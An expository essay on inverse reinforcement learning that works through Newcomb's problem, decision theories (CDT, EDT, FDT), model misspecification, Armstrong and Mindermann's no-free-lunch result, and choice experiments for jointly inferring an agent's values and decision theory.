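The general theorem allows for every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate warn that their negative results may fail when the learner considers only a restricted set, since the restriction might remove all the counterexamples. In Newcomb's problem, however, a counterexample remains even if the learner considers only reward functions of the form w × dollars. As shown earlier, an EDT agent that likes money (w > 0) and a CDT agent that dislikes it (w < 0) both take one box. So f(R₁) = g(R₂) for opposite reward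 functions, and the fourth condition fails.

The softmax model also lets us calculate how wrong the learner will be. Let w now be the value of 1,000 dollars to the agent, let q be 0.99, and suppose the learner has watched long enough to know the agent's exact choice probabilities. For an EDT agent, taking one box is better by 979w. A learner that assumes CDT calculates that taking one box is worse by whatever value it assigns to 1,000 dollars, so it can match the probabilities only by setting that value to −979w. If a CDT agent likes money and the learner assumes EDT, the learner infers a dislike of money 979 times weaker than the agent's liking for it.

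Allowing for more noise in the agent's choices doesn't help, because the softmax is robust only if the agent's most frequent action is optimal under the learner's model. A one-boxer who likes money usually takes one box, which is the worse of the two actions under CDT.

The predictor does not have to be good, either. Let q be 0.51, and let the CDT agent think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. The two transition functions then differ by only one percentage point. The probability that the opaque box is full is 0.51 under one and 0.50 under the other if the agent takes one box, and 0.49 and 0.50 if it takes both. But EDT prefers one box by 19,000 dollars and CDT prefers both by 1,000, so the learner still gets the sign wrong. An observer who compared only the probabilities might have called this model approximately right.

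Requiring w to be non-negative, on the assumption that nobody dislikes money, still leaves the learner with a wrong answer. A softmax learner that assumes CDT then predicts one-boxing at most half the time, so no value of w fits an agent that one-boxes almost always. The fourth condition now holds, but the third fails. The best fit is w = 0, which describes an agent that doesn't care about money, although the poor fit might alert someone to the problem.

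The comparison with transition probabilities has limits. An engineer can usually correct a wrong transition function by studying the environment more closely. Here, more data about the boxes may not help, because the learner and the agent can agree on everything about them, including q, and still disagree about which probabilities to use in the calculation. The comparison also assumes a fixed transition function, so it doesn't extend to games in which the predictor responds to the agent's whole policy.

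### Errors in the noise level

A wrong β is far less serious. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what it does to a learner that uses the maximum-entropy model. If the learner assumes β and the agent's true value is β′, the agent behaves exactly as an agent with the assumed β would if its reward function were

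(β′ / β) × R

The softmax has the same property. In the room with the table, an agent that values 1,000 dollars at 1 and has a β of 4 takes the money 98 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 2 will infer that the agent values the money at 2. The learner gets the strength of the preference wrong but still places every option correctly relative to the others.

This error still causes some loss, which Villin and colleagues bound by a quantity that grows with the square of (β′ / β − 1). The squared factor is only 0.01 when β is wrong by 10 per cent, but it reaches 1 when the agent is twice as reliable as the learner supposed. No number of extra demonstrations removes the loss. It arises because Villin and colleagues also count unpredictability as part of the score, and a learner that has doubled all the rewards will act too decisively.

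The scale also matters when comparing people. Suppose two people want a flat equally, but one chooses more steadily than the other. A learner that assumes the same β for both will infer that the steadier one wants it more. A similar error can occur when one person chooses groceries in a hurry and a mortgage with care. By the result in the table, the softmax learner will still find her best policy, but it may overestimate how much she cares about mortgages compared with groceries.

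If an observer has to guess β, it seems better to guess low. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a new Bayesian method. They simulated agents in gridworlds at four levels of reliability, from random to optimal, and had the learner assume each of the four levels for each agent. They repeated each pairing with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed the agent was less reliable than it was. With more data, the size of the error mattered more, but a slight underestimate still appeared better than an overestimate.

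One likely reason is that an overconfident learner gives too much weight to the agent's mistakes. If an agent that likes money once fails to take the 1,000 dollars, a learner with β at 2 multiplies the odds that the agent dislikes money by about 7, while a learner with β at 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. The evidence is limited, though, because Bajgar and colleagues ran this test only in gridworlds and measured how much probability the learner gave to the truly optimal action, not how accurately it inferred the rewards.

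A low β also softens the effect of assuming the wrong decision theory. The learner that assumed CDT became 88 per cent confident that a one-boxer dislikes money when β was 2, but it would be only 62 per cent confident if β were 0.5. It would still update in the wrong direction, and it would also learn less from the table, where the evidence is not misleading.

### Good predictions from wrong values

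*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, 2017) argues that testing an IRL learner's predictions is not enough to catch a harmful error in its assumed model of choice. Machine-learning researchers routinely test a model by holding back part of their data and checking whether the model predicts it. This works if the goal is accurate prediction. But an agent's values are hidden variables, which the data never contain, so a misspecified model can predict the agent's choices well and still infer the wrong values.

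The one-boxer is an extreme case, because a learner that assumes CDT and a hatred of money will correctly predict one-boxing in each of the next hundred games. Testing the learner on held-out data from the same game can only make it look better.

Bajgar and colleagues report something similar in experiments with AVRIL, an older method that they hoped to improve on. In a grid of nine squares, with a reward of 100 at the goal and a penalty of 30 at an obstacle, AVRIL estimated that every square was worth close to zero, but its predictions of the agent's moves were consistent with the demonstrations. Its estimates of the reward also had far too little uncertainty in five squares, with a standard deviation below 0.2 where a slower, more exact method gave between 40 and 64.

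They then compared the two methods on 100 random grids of 64 squares, using demonstrations that covered at most 25 of the squares. AVRIL's predictions were only slightly further from the exact method's than the new method's were, with an average distance of 0.25 compared with 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was much larger when the learner used its inferred rewards to plan. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100, the new method scored 71 and AVRIL scored −22. AVRIL did worse because of its approximations, since both methods assumed the right model of the agent. But the result shows that a method may predict fairly well and still infer the rewards badly.

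### When the error cancels

A learner that infers the wrong values can still choose the right action. Suppose the learner has watched the one-boxer, assumed CDT, and inferred that the agent hates money. If it then plays Newcomb's game on the agent's behalf, applying CDT to the inferred values, it will leave the thousand dollars and take only the opaque box. It will most likely get a million dollars, which the agent in fact wants.

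The two errors cancel because f(R′) = g(R*) by construction. If the learner applies the model it assumed to the reward function it inferred, in the same problem, it gets the agent's behaviour. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to imitate the agent. Skalse and Abate distinguish this use of IRL from trying to understand what an agent wants, and were mainly concerned with the second. Their definition of robustness therefore compares the two reward functions under the same transition probabilities, and does not count the learner as successful just because its errors cancel.

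The cancellation fails if only one of the two errors is corrected. If an engineer replaces CDT with EDT but keeps the inferred values, the learner looks for the option with the lowest expected payout and takes both boxes. This costs the agent about 979,000 dollars on average. Anyone who changes the decision theory therefore has to infer the values again from the original choices.

Changing the problem has similar effects. The learner that combines CDT with a hatred of money leaves the thousand behind however inaccurate the predictor is. If the predictor tosses a coin, the real agent would take both boxes, so the learner's choice forgoes 1,000 dollars. In the room with the table, the decision theories agree, so the learner's wrong decision theory no longer cancels the error in its values, and it leaves the money where it is.

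Using an inferred reward function in a new environment is risky even when the model of the agent is right. Skalse and Abate found that, under the standard models, the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless in the environment where the learner inferred it, but that the reward's transfer to other environments can't be guaranteed. The usual remedy is to observe the agent in several environments. Villin and colleagues simulated this with 100 demonstrations and tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was about 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one environment and about 0.03 when they came from a varied set of ten.

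Villin and colleagues' guarantees for such transfer allow the agent to depart somewhat from the learner's model, but only if a single reward function, close to the true one, explains the agent's behaviour in every environment where the learner observes it. A wrong β can meet this condition, because it multiplies all the rewards by the same number in every environment. Assuming the wrong decision theory violates the condition, as when a learner that assumes CDT infers that the one-boxer hates money when it faces the two boxes and likes money when it faces the table.

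## Why values and decision theory must be learned together

A learner that doesn't know which decision theory an agent follows can treat the theory as a second unknown and try to infer both. The objection in *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* was that the learner would have to find out the theory first. The agent's choices seem to be no help, because they lead in a circle. One-boxing shows that an agent follows EDT if it likes money, and that it likes money if it follows EDT. Set out in steps, the argument is:

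1. An agent's behaviour reveals its values only to someone who knows its decision theory.
2. An agent's behaviour reveals its decision theory only to someone who knows its values.
3. The learner has no evidence about either except behaviour.
4. So the learner can find out neither.

### Circles and simultaneous equations

The equation x + y = 10 determines x or y only if the other is already known. The same is true of x − y = 2. Together, the two equations give x = 6 and y = 4.

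Something similar may be true of choices. Premises 1 and 2 are true of one-boxing if they are claims about a single choice, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because another choice might supply the second equation. The conclusion does follow if the premises cover everything an agent might ever do, but then they assume what the argument was supposed to show, that no combination of choices is enough.

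Economists have a version of the same problem. A person's choices depend on what she wants and on what she expects each action to lead to, and an observer sees neither. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually assume that her expectations match the real probabilities. Sometimes they can instead treat the reward as known and infer her beliefs from her choices. For example, a player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2024 result that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both their rewards and their discount factors.

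*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and using it either to fit a model of how people choose or to learn a direct mapping from behaviour to rewards. As in the server example, premise 3 does not hold for this approach, because the rewards are known from a source other than behaviour.

### Inferring both at once

A Bayesian learner doesn't have to settle one question before it starts on the other. It can assign a probability to every combination of a decision theory D and a reward function R:

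P(D, R | O) ∝ P(O | D, R) × P(D) × P(R)

This is the formula for Bayesian IRL with one more unknown, assuming the learner initially treats an agent's theory and values as independent. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent here follows either CDT or EDT, either likes or dislikes money, and always takes the option its theory ranks highest. The predictor's accuracy q is 0.99. The table shows what happens when the learner sees the agent take one box, first for a learner that was already 99 per cent confident that the agent likes money, and then for one that had no idea whether it does.

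| The agent | Predicted choice | Confident learner: before | After | Ignorant learner: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows CDT, likes money | both boxes | 49.5% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| follows CDT, dislikes money | one box | 0.5% | 1% | 25% | 50% |
| follows EDT, likes money | one box | 49.5% | 99% | 25% | 50% |
| follows EDT, dislikes money | both boxes | 0.5% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The confident learner started with even odds on the theory and now assigns 99 per cent to EDT. Its confidence that the agent likes money is unchanged. The ignorant learner still assigns 50 per cent to EDT and 50 per cent to the agent liking money. It has eliminated two of the four combinations, but has learned only which values go with which theory. Another thousand games won't help it, because both remaining combinations predict one-boxing every time.

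There is a simple rule for other priors. After one-boxing, the odds that the agent follows EDT and likes money are

(prior odds on EDT) × (prior odds on liking money)

Suppose the learner starts out 99 per cent sure that the agent likes money and 90 per cent sure that it follows CDT. Given the evidence, the odds that the agent likes money and doesn't follow CDT, rather than dislikes money and does, are 1/9 × 99, or 11 to 1. The learner concludes that the agent probably doesn't follow CDT, and becomes slightly less sure that it likes money, at 92 per cent. If the learner had started out 99.9 per cent sure of CDT, the odds would be only about 1 to 10, and it would conclude with 91 per cent confidence that the agent dislikes money. A learner that simply assumes CDT is the extreme case, and it gets the values wrong because the evidence can change only its beliefs about them.

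If the agent sometimes makes mistakes, repetition does seem to help the ignorant learner. With a softmax at β = 2 and 1,000 dollars worth 1 or −1 to the agent, a CDT agent that dislikes money takes one box 88 per cent of the time. An EDT agent that likes money has 979 times as much at stake and practically always takes one box. After seeing twenty one-boxings, the learner would be about 93 per cent sure of EDT. But a CDT agent that disliked money 979 times as strongly would one-box just as reliably, and the learner favours EDT only because it ruled out such an agent at the start.

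None of this explains where the confident learner got its 99 per cent. Most people have learned that others like money by watching them earn and spend it all their lives. But drawing that conclusion from behaviour already assumes that people tend to do what gets them what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* examines what a learner can infer without any such assumption.

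### Every reward function fits some planner

In this framework a planner, written p, is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, including planners that nobody would call rational. (In the formulas for Newcomb's problem, p was the chance that the opaque box is full.) The observer knows the environment and the human's entire policy π, which is what she would do in every state, so the observer can learn nothing more by watching her. Policies are deterministic, and a reward function gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

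Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Their one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose a woman picks up the cash in the room with the table and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In one pair of values and planner compatible with her behavior, she wants to be poor, and her planner would make anyone do these things whatever they wanted. This pair is absurd, but it predicts everything she will ever do.

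Her behaviour does restrict the planner a little, since it must be able to produce π from some reward function. It doesn't restrict the reward function at all. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of the policy is a sum over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

and this has no value until somebody supplies P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. The editor's note to Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, asks whether machine learning could learn people's biases and rewards simultaneously, and gives the answer as "Not without more assumptions."

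A helper that acts on the wrong reward function can do a great deal of harm. The regret of a policy under R, written Reg(π, R), is how much less total reward it earns than the best policy would. For any policy π the helper might follow,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R′)

where the left side takes the worst case over all reward functions, and the right side takes it over all policies as well. Whatever the helper does, then, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as regret can ever be.

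To see why, suppose that R is the reward function under which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, and that they earn 10 and −10. A helper whose policy earns 4 has a regret of 6 if R is right. If −R is right, the same policy earns −4 when the best would earn 10, so its regret is 14. A policy that earns 0 has a regret of 10 either way, which is half of the maximum of 20, and no policy has a regret below 10 under both. The helper cannot learn which reward function is right by watching the human, because R and −R are each compatible with what she does under some planner.

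Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this bound in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. In a published review, a NIPS 2018 reviewer complained that the submitted paper claimed to introduce the theorem, and the final version credits Everitt and colleagues. The bound concerns the worst case. Estimating how likely that case is requires a prior over reward functions, which the learner does not yet have.

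### Whether simplicity helps

Results of this kind go by the name of "no free lunch" theorems, because they show that no method can do well if every hypothesis is allowed. The standard escape is to favour simple hypotheses, and a planner that ignores what the agent values certainly looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They find that the contrived hypotheses are among the simplest. Three "degenerate" pairs are compatible with any policy π:

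| Pair | What the agent values | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing: every action is worth 0 | It follows π whatever it values |
| (p_g, R_π) | Following π: the action π prescribes is worth 1, any other 0 | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Not following π: the action π prescribes is worth −1, any other 0 | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

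None of them attributes any interest in money to the woman with the boxes. They are simple because they contain little besides π. For every compatible pair, applying p to R produces π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines to that program, such as "return 0", a search for the largest number, or a minus sign. If converting any compatible pair into each of these takes at most c extra bits in a given programming language, the three pairs are provably within c bits of the simplest compatible pair.

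The other result concerns the true pair, whatever it is. For any planner p, define the negated planner −p by

−p(R) = p(−R)

The planner −p treats everything the agent wants as something to avoid, and everything it wants to avoid as something to pursue. Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice, so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R). In a language where a minus sign adds little to the length of a description, the two pairs are also about equally complex.

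An agent that likes money and follows EDT behaves exactly like one that dislikes money and always takes the option that EDT ranks lowest. Offering cash would rule out a CDT agent that dislikes money, because that agent would refuse it. But the agent that takes EDT's lowest-ranked option would accept the cash, and no experiment on its choices could distinguish it from the EDT agent that likes money.

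Both results depend on the language used to measure complexity. The complexities that two languages assign to the same thing differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. A language could even use the single character 0 to stand for the true planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which c is "intuitively low enough", and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

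The specially designed language is a weak objection, because its designer would already have to know the answer. The size of the constant c is a stronger one. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of only 10 bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1. The theorem limits the difference in length between (p, R) and (−p, −R) but doesn't establish which is shorter. A learner with a simplicity prior might therefore become quite confident in one of them, but only because of how its language represents minus signs. This confidence isn't quite the same as being unable to tell the two apart, but it is no better as a guide to what somebody wants. A NIPS reviewer likewise objected that the constant in the submitted version had no upper limit, and that the result meant little if the constant was large.

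### The part without a proof

A learner that favours simplicity could still succeed if the true pair were simpler than the degenerate ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient* argues informally that it isn't. Its Conjecture 9 states that any pair people would accept as a reasonable account of someone's biases and values is not close to the simplest compatible pair.

A reasonable account has to contain a lot of detail about people's mistakes. For example, people suffer from anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect their judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because in two of them the agent never makes a mistake,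 and in the other it makes the same mistake at every step.

Judgements of rationality also vary in ways that have little to do with the person being judged. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. An account of someone's biases therefore contains information about whoever wrote it, and that information is not in the observed person's policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one. The paper calls this failure indicative, "though not a proof".

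These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but it may not be more complex than the alternatives, because every alternative has to reproduce human behaviour, which is also complex. Suppose brains produce behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a set of goals. The shortest program for the behaviour might then contain both. The degenerate pairs are built from that program, so they would be slightly longer than the true pair.

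In an earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann stated the claim as a theorem that explicitly assumed that describing the policy together with its mistakes takes substantially more bits than describing the policy alone. They conceded that a simple way of getting from one description to the other would undermine this assumption. The NIPS reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in their reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

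A similar argument could be made about physics, where simplicity is still useful. A physicist could describe the history of the universe as an empty beginning plus a law that lists every event, and this would be about as short as the shortest program for the events themselves. For predicting events, any description that gets them right will do, just as any compatible pair will do for predicting what a person does. But the helper has to separate the pair and act on R alone. Physicists face a problem closer to this when they ask what would have happened under different starting conditions, and the strange law would not work there either.

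If Conjecture 9 is false, simplicity might remove the degenerate pairs, but the negated pair would remain. Other definitions of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the pair with zero reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures, such as an agent that values nothing in half of all states and values following π in the other half.

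### The ordinary ambiguity

As the little world of four states showed, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when the learner knows exactly how the agent chooses. This is a separate problem, and much less serious. Kang gives the precise result for an agent that follows the softmax with a known β, in a known environment with a known discount factor. Two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, that is, if some function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, satisfies

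R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × Φ(s′)

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 in the room with the table and 0 everywhere else. Under R₂, the reward for walking into the room is 4.5 lower, and the reward for the agent's next move, whatever it is, is 5 higher. When the agent is in the corridor, that later 5 is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the changes cancel and the agent has as much reason to go in as before. Inside the room, the rewards for taking the cash and for leaving it both rise by 5, so that choice doesn't change either.

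Some ambiguity has to remain because there are more rewards to find than independent numbers to infer them from. With 5 states and 4 actions, there are 20 rewards. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a complete record of behaviour supplies only 3 independent numbers per state, or 15 in total. The 5 remaining degrees of freedom correspond to the 5 values of Φ. If β is unknown, the scale of the rewards is also undetermined.

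Economists deal with this by choosing one action in each state and treating its reward as known. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine. In the example of the cash on the table, we did the same thing by setting the value of leaving with nothing at 0.

When the planner is unknown, setting one action's reward to 0 doesn't separate R from −R, because −0 is also 0. Potential shaping can't turn liking money into disliking it, because it adds the same amount to every option in a one-step choice, but an unknown planner can. Watching an optimal agent in enough environments removes the part of the ordinary ambiguity that matters for new tasks, but (−p, −R) matches (p, R) in all of them.

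Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a cautious way to act when several reward functions fit the evidence. They call these functions the "feasible set" and recommend the option with the best worst-case result across it. This can work well if the set is small. But if any planner is possible, the set contains every reward function, and the half-maximal regret bound limits how well this method can do.

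### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

The learner needs a reason to prefer one compatible pair to another. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, which distinguishes (p, R) from (p′, R′) even though p(R) = p′(R′). Because the two pairs predict the same behaviour, no observation of behaviour could support the assumption. The easiest way to express it is to change the prior over pairs.

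Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a spelling bee contestant who has to spell "normative". The contestant says N, O, A, swears, says "I'm such an idiot" and goes red. Anyone watching would say that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly and slipped. But the behaviour also fits a planner on which the contestant wanted to get it wrong, and the swearing and blushing were just more of the planner's output. To reject the second account, the learner has to assume that expressions of regret are evidence of what a person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this assumption needs careful handling, since nobody would want a machine that set out to minimise displays of shame.

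A preference for simple explanations becomes useful again once the learner has accepted that some displays of shame indicate failure. Assuming that most of them do is simpler than inventing a separate meaning for each.

People evidently make such assumptions all the time. The theorems apply to human observers as well as machines, yet people often agree about what others want and when others have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and did not come from observation. The confident learner's 99 per cent probability that the agent likes money depends on an assumption of this kind, and any human observer of Newcomb's problem would make the same assumption.

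The forum page *reward learning summary* suggests a way to make one such assumption precise. Each planner gets a score equal to the average reward it would earn for a randomly chosen reward function, and planners with higher scores are treated as more probable. The page calls this an "evolutionary prior", on the reasoning that planners that usually achieve their goals are more likely to exist. This prior would strongly penalize −p whenever p performs at all well, and would also penalize planners that ignore their reward function. It would do less to decide between CDT and EDT. The two theories earn the same reward in problems where they agree, so any difference in their scores would depend on how many Newcomb-like problems the test included and how it treated the predictor.

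### A short list of decision theories

Under the proposal to learn an agent's decision theory, the learner chooses among a few planners, such as CDT, EDT and FDT, rather than among all possible planners. None of these few ignores the agent's values or works against them. The proof that every reward function fits some planner uses a planner outside this list, and the negated pair also requires one outside it. The theorems therefore don't show that a learner restricted to this list must fail.

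Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about an earlier study by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which simulated agents with different tastes walked around a small grid of restaurants. The learner considered six planners. The agent could be noisily rational, liable to temptation and aware of it, or liable to temptation and unaware of it, and in each case it either knew which restaurants were open or didn't. Armstrong and Mindermann write that "it is no surprise" that inferring planner and reward together worked well with so few planners.

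Even so, some of the study's conclusions left two possibilities open, for instance that either the agent's choices were very noisy or it was unaware of its own weakness. Very noisy choices look much like those of someone who hardly cares which restaurant she visits, so the learner could explain them by either noise or indifference. The ignorant learner is in the same position after seeing an agent one-box.

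A short list of theories also isn't enough if the learner allows every reward function. R_π, for example, gives 1 to whatever action the agent takes and 0 to the rest. Because this reward depends only on the act itself, and not on what the act causes or is evidence for, CDT, EDT and FDT all tell an agent with these values to follow π. Each theory on the list can therefore explain any behaviour, and the agent's choices can't show which one it uses. The earlier CDT agent, which likes money but takes one box because it has a scruple about looking greedy, is a milder case of the same problem. The learner therefore needs a normative assumption about values as well as theories. It has to restrict the values it considers, or at least give a low prior to those that reward acts themselves in whatever way fits the behaviour.

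With both restrictions in place, the circularity argument is much weaker. Suppose the learner considers only CDT and EDT, and only agents that like or dislike money. In Newcomb's problem, CDT leads to the same choice as the negated version of EDT, which is why one-boxing left the ignorant learner undecided. But this isn't true of every problem. If there is cash on a table, for example, only an agent that likes money will pick it up, whether it follows CDT or EDT.

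## Which choices would show what decision theory an agent uses

An agent that likes money takes $1,000 from a table whether it follows CDT, EDT or FDT. An observer can therefore learn something about the agent's values before knowing its decision theory, and then use those values to infer the theory. This would avoid the apparent circularity of needing the theory to infer the values and the values to infer the theory, but only under certain assumptions, and the observer still couldn't infer some values and beliefs.

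### Starting where the theories agree

A choice is an "agreement choice" if all the theories on the learner's list rank its options the same way. The table adds an agreement choice to the example in which the learner doesn't know whether the agent follows CDT or EDT, or whether the agent likes money.

| The agent | Cash on a table, no predictor | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| follows CDT, likes money | takes it | both boxes |
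| follows CDT, dislikes money | leaves it | one box |
| follows EDT, likes money | takes it | one box |
| follows EDT, dislikes money | leaves it | both boxes |

No two rows are the same, so if the agent makes no mistakes, one choice of each kind is enough to identify it.

If the agent makes mistakes, the learner needs a little more data. With β at 2, seeing the agent take the cash from the table three times makes the learner 99.8 per cent sure that it likes money. If the agent then takes one box, the learner becomes 89 per cent sure that it follows EDT, and 98 per cent sure if it does so again. Taking the cash also rules out a CDT agent that hates money 979 times as strongly as the EDT agent likes it. That agent would one-box just as reliably, but it would almost never take the cash.

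A CDT agent has the same 1,000 dollars at stake in both settings, so it should take both boxes about as often as it takes the cash. If an agent takes the cash 88 times in 100 but never takes both boxes, carelessness isn't a good explanation for the difference.

Two-boxing is harder to interpret than one-boxing. Suppose a woman needs exactly 1,000 dollars for an operation and has no use for more. Taking both boxes guarantees her the operation, while taking only the opaque box gives her a 0.99 probability of getting it, so she takes both even if she follows EDT. One-boxing rules out CDT for anyone who always prefers more money to less and accepts that her choice can't affect the contents of the box. To interpret two-boxing, the observer has to know how the agent values gambles. The observer can learn this from the agent's choices between ordinary lotteries, because such lotteries involve no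 predictor and the theories agree about them.

All of this assumes that the agent has the same values in both settings. Economists make a similar assumption when they predict how people would behave under a new policy. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish car buyers want under Denmark's very high tax on new cars, then predicted what they would do under lower taxes. The prediction would fail if a tax cut changed what people want from a car. Similarly, a predictor might change what people want from a box, for instance if they feel ashamed to look greedy in front of the predictor.

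An agreement choice that looks more like Newcomb's problem reduces this risk. For example, a coin could decide whether to fill the opaque box, with everything else unchanged. All three theories would then favour taking both boxes, so someone who still left the thousand behind would probably feel it was wrong to take it.

But the coin can't reveal values that involve the predictor itself. Someone might enjoy proving a predictor right, want to be visibly trustworthy to strangers, or care about doing whatever her copies do. These values affect her behaviour only in Newcomb-like choices, where the theories disagree, so choices where the theories agree can't reveal them.

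The learner also has to assume that the agent isn't minimising its reward, because no choice could expose such an agent.

### Changing the sums and the predictor's accuracy

A CDT agent that would pay $1,500 to prove the predictor right takes the cash from the table, takes both boxes when a coin toss decides whether the opaque one is filled, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent that likes money would make the same choices, but changing the sum in the transparent box will distinguish the two agents.

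Let s be that sum. An EDT agent with linear utility takes one box as long as

q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + s

which is the same as

s < (2q − 1) × 1,000,000

The CDT agent takes one box as long as s is below 1,500, whatever the predictor's accuracy.

| Predictor's accuracy q | EDT agent switches to both boxes at | CDT agent that would pay 1,500 switches at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 980,000 | 1,500 |
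| 0.75 | 500,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.51 | 20,000 | 1,500 |

Changing s, the amount in the transparent box, would not be enough on its own to tell the two theories apart. When the predictor's accuracy q is 0.99, a CDT agent that would pay 980,000 dollars to prove the predictor right switches to two-boxing at the same s as an EDT agent. When q is 0.75, the EDT agent switches at 500,000 dollars, but the CDT agent still switches at 980,000. To match the EDT agent at every accuracy, the CDT agent would have to value one-boxing at exactly (2q − 1) × 1,000,000 dollars, and at twice that if the million-dollar prize doubled. One can write such a reward function, but it is debatable whether it would still describe a value.

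The exact switching points depend on how the agent values large sums. If its utility is the square root of the money it receives, the EDT agent's switching point at q = 0.75 falls from 500,000 to about 372,000. The observer should therefore first use lotteries to measure the agent's attitude to risk.

Economists use a similar method to find out how much people care about the future. A worker who stays in her job may like the work, or she may be waiting for her pension. To tell which, an economist can look for something that affects her future but not her present reward, such as a new rule about pensions paid ten years from now. If she cares only about the present, the new rule won't affect her decision. If she responds, the size of her response helps measure her discount factor.

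The predictor's accuracy can play the same role in Newcomb's problem. Changing it alters what each choice is evidence for, but not the sums in the boxes or anything the choice causes, so a CDT agent has no reason to respond. The first method assumes that the pension rule doesn't affect how much the worker enjoys her job today, and the second assumes that the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect how much the agent enjoys proving it right. The second assumption could easily be false, since the agent may find it more satisfying to prove a good predictor right than a poor one.

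### Three problems for three theories

The smoking lesion problem can distinguish EDT from FDT, whereas changing the stakes in Newcomb's problem can't, because both theories assign the same expected values to the choices there. In Yudkowsky and Soares' version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at the equivalent of 1,000 dollars and not dying of cancer at 1,000,000. An EDT agent will refrain if smoking would raise its estimated probability of having the lesion by more than about 0.1 percentage points. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because neither smoking nor the agent's way of deciding affects the lesion.

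The third problem is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent, seeing both boxes full, would leave the thousand. If both boxes are full, CDT and EDT agents take both, and an FDT agent takes only the million.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Transparent boxes, both full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | smoke | two boxes |
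| EDT | one box | refrain | two boxes |
| FDT | one box | smoke | one box |

If the agent likes money and follows one of these theories, its choices in any two of the problems are enough to identify the theory. The third problem is a check, because only three of the eight possible combinations of choices fit any theory on the list. For instance, an agent that two-boxes and refrains from smoking fits none of them.

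Both of the new problems are difficult to use in practice. An agent with the lesion may notice how much it wants to smoke, and that craving is already evidence of the lesion. Smoking then gives it no further evidence, so a self-aware EDT agent may smoke and look like an FDT agent. This is the "tickle defence" of EDT.

The problem with transparent boxes is that agents who would take both rarely see the million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an observer who watches 100 EDT agents will see about one of them find it. The others find it missing and take the thousand, as FDT agents would in the same position. Whether the million is there is still evidence about the agent, since it is 99 times as likely to be there for an FDT agent as for an EDT agent, but that evidence comes from the predictor's knowledge of the agent and not from the agent's choice.

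Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure and is easier to imagine. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if she believes its promise to pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once safe, CDT and EDT agents see no reason to pay, while an FDT agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would pay the driver but would take both transparent boxes, and suggest that this may be because the hitchhiker case has moral overtones. Those overtones make the case a poor test of decision theory, because someone may pay out of gratitude.

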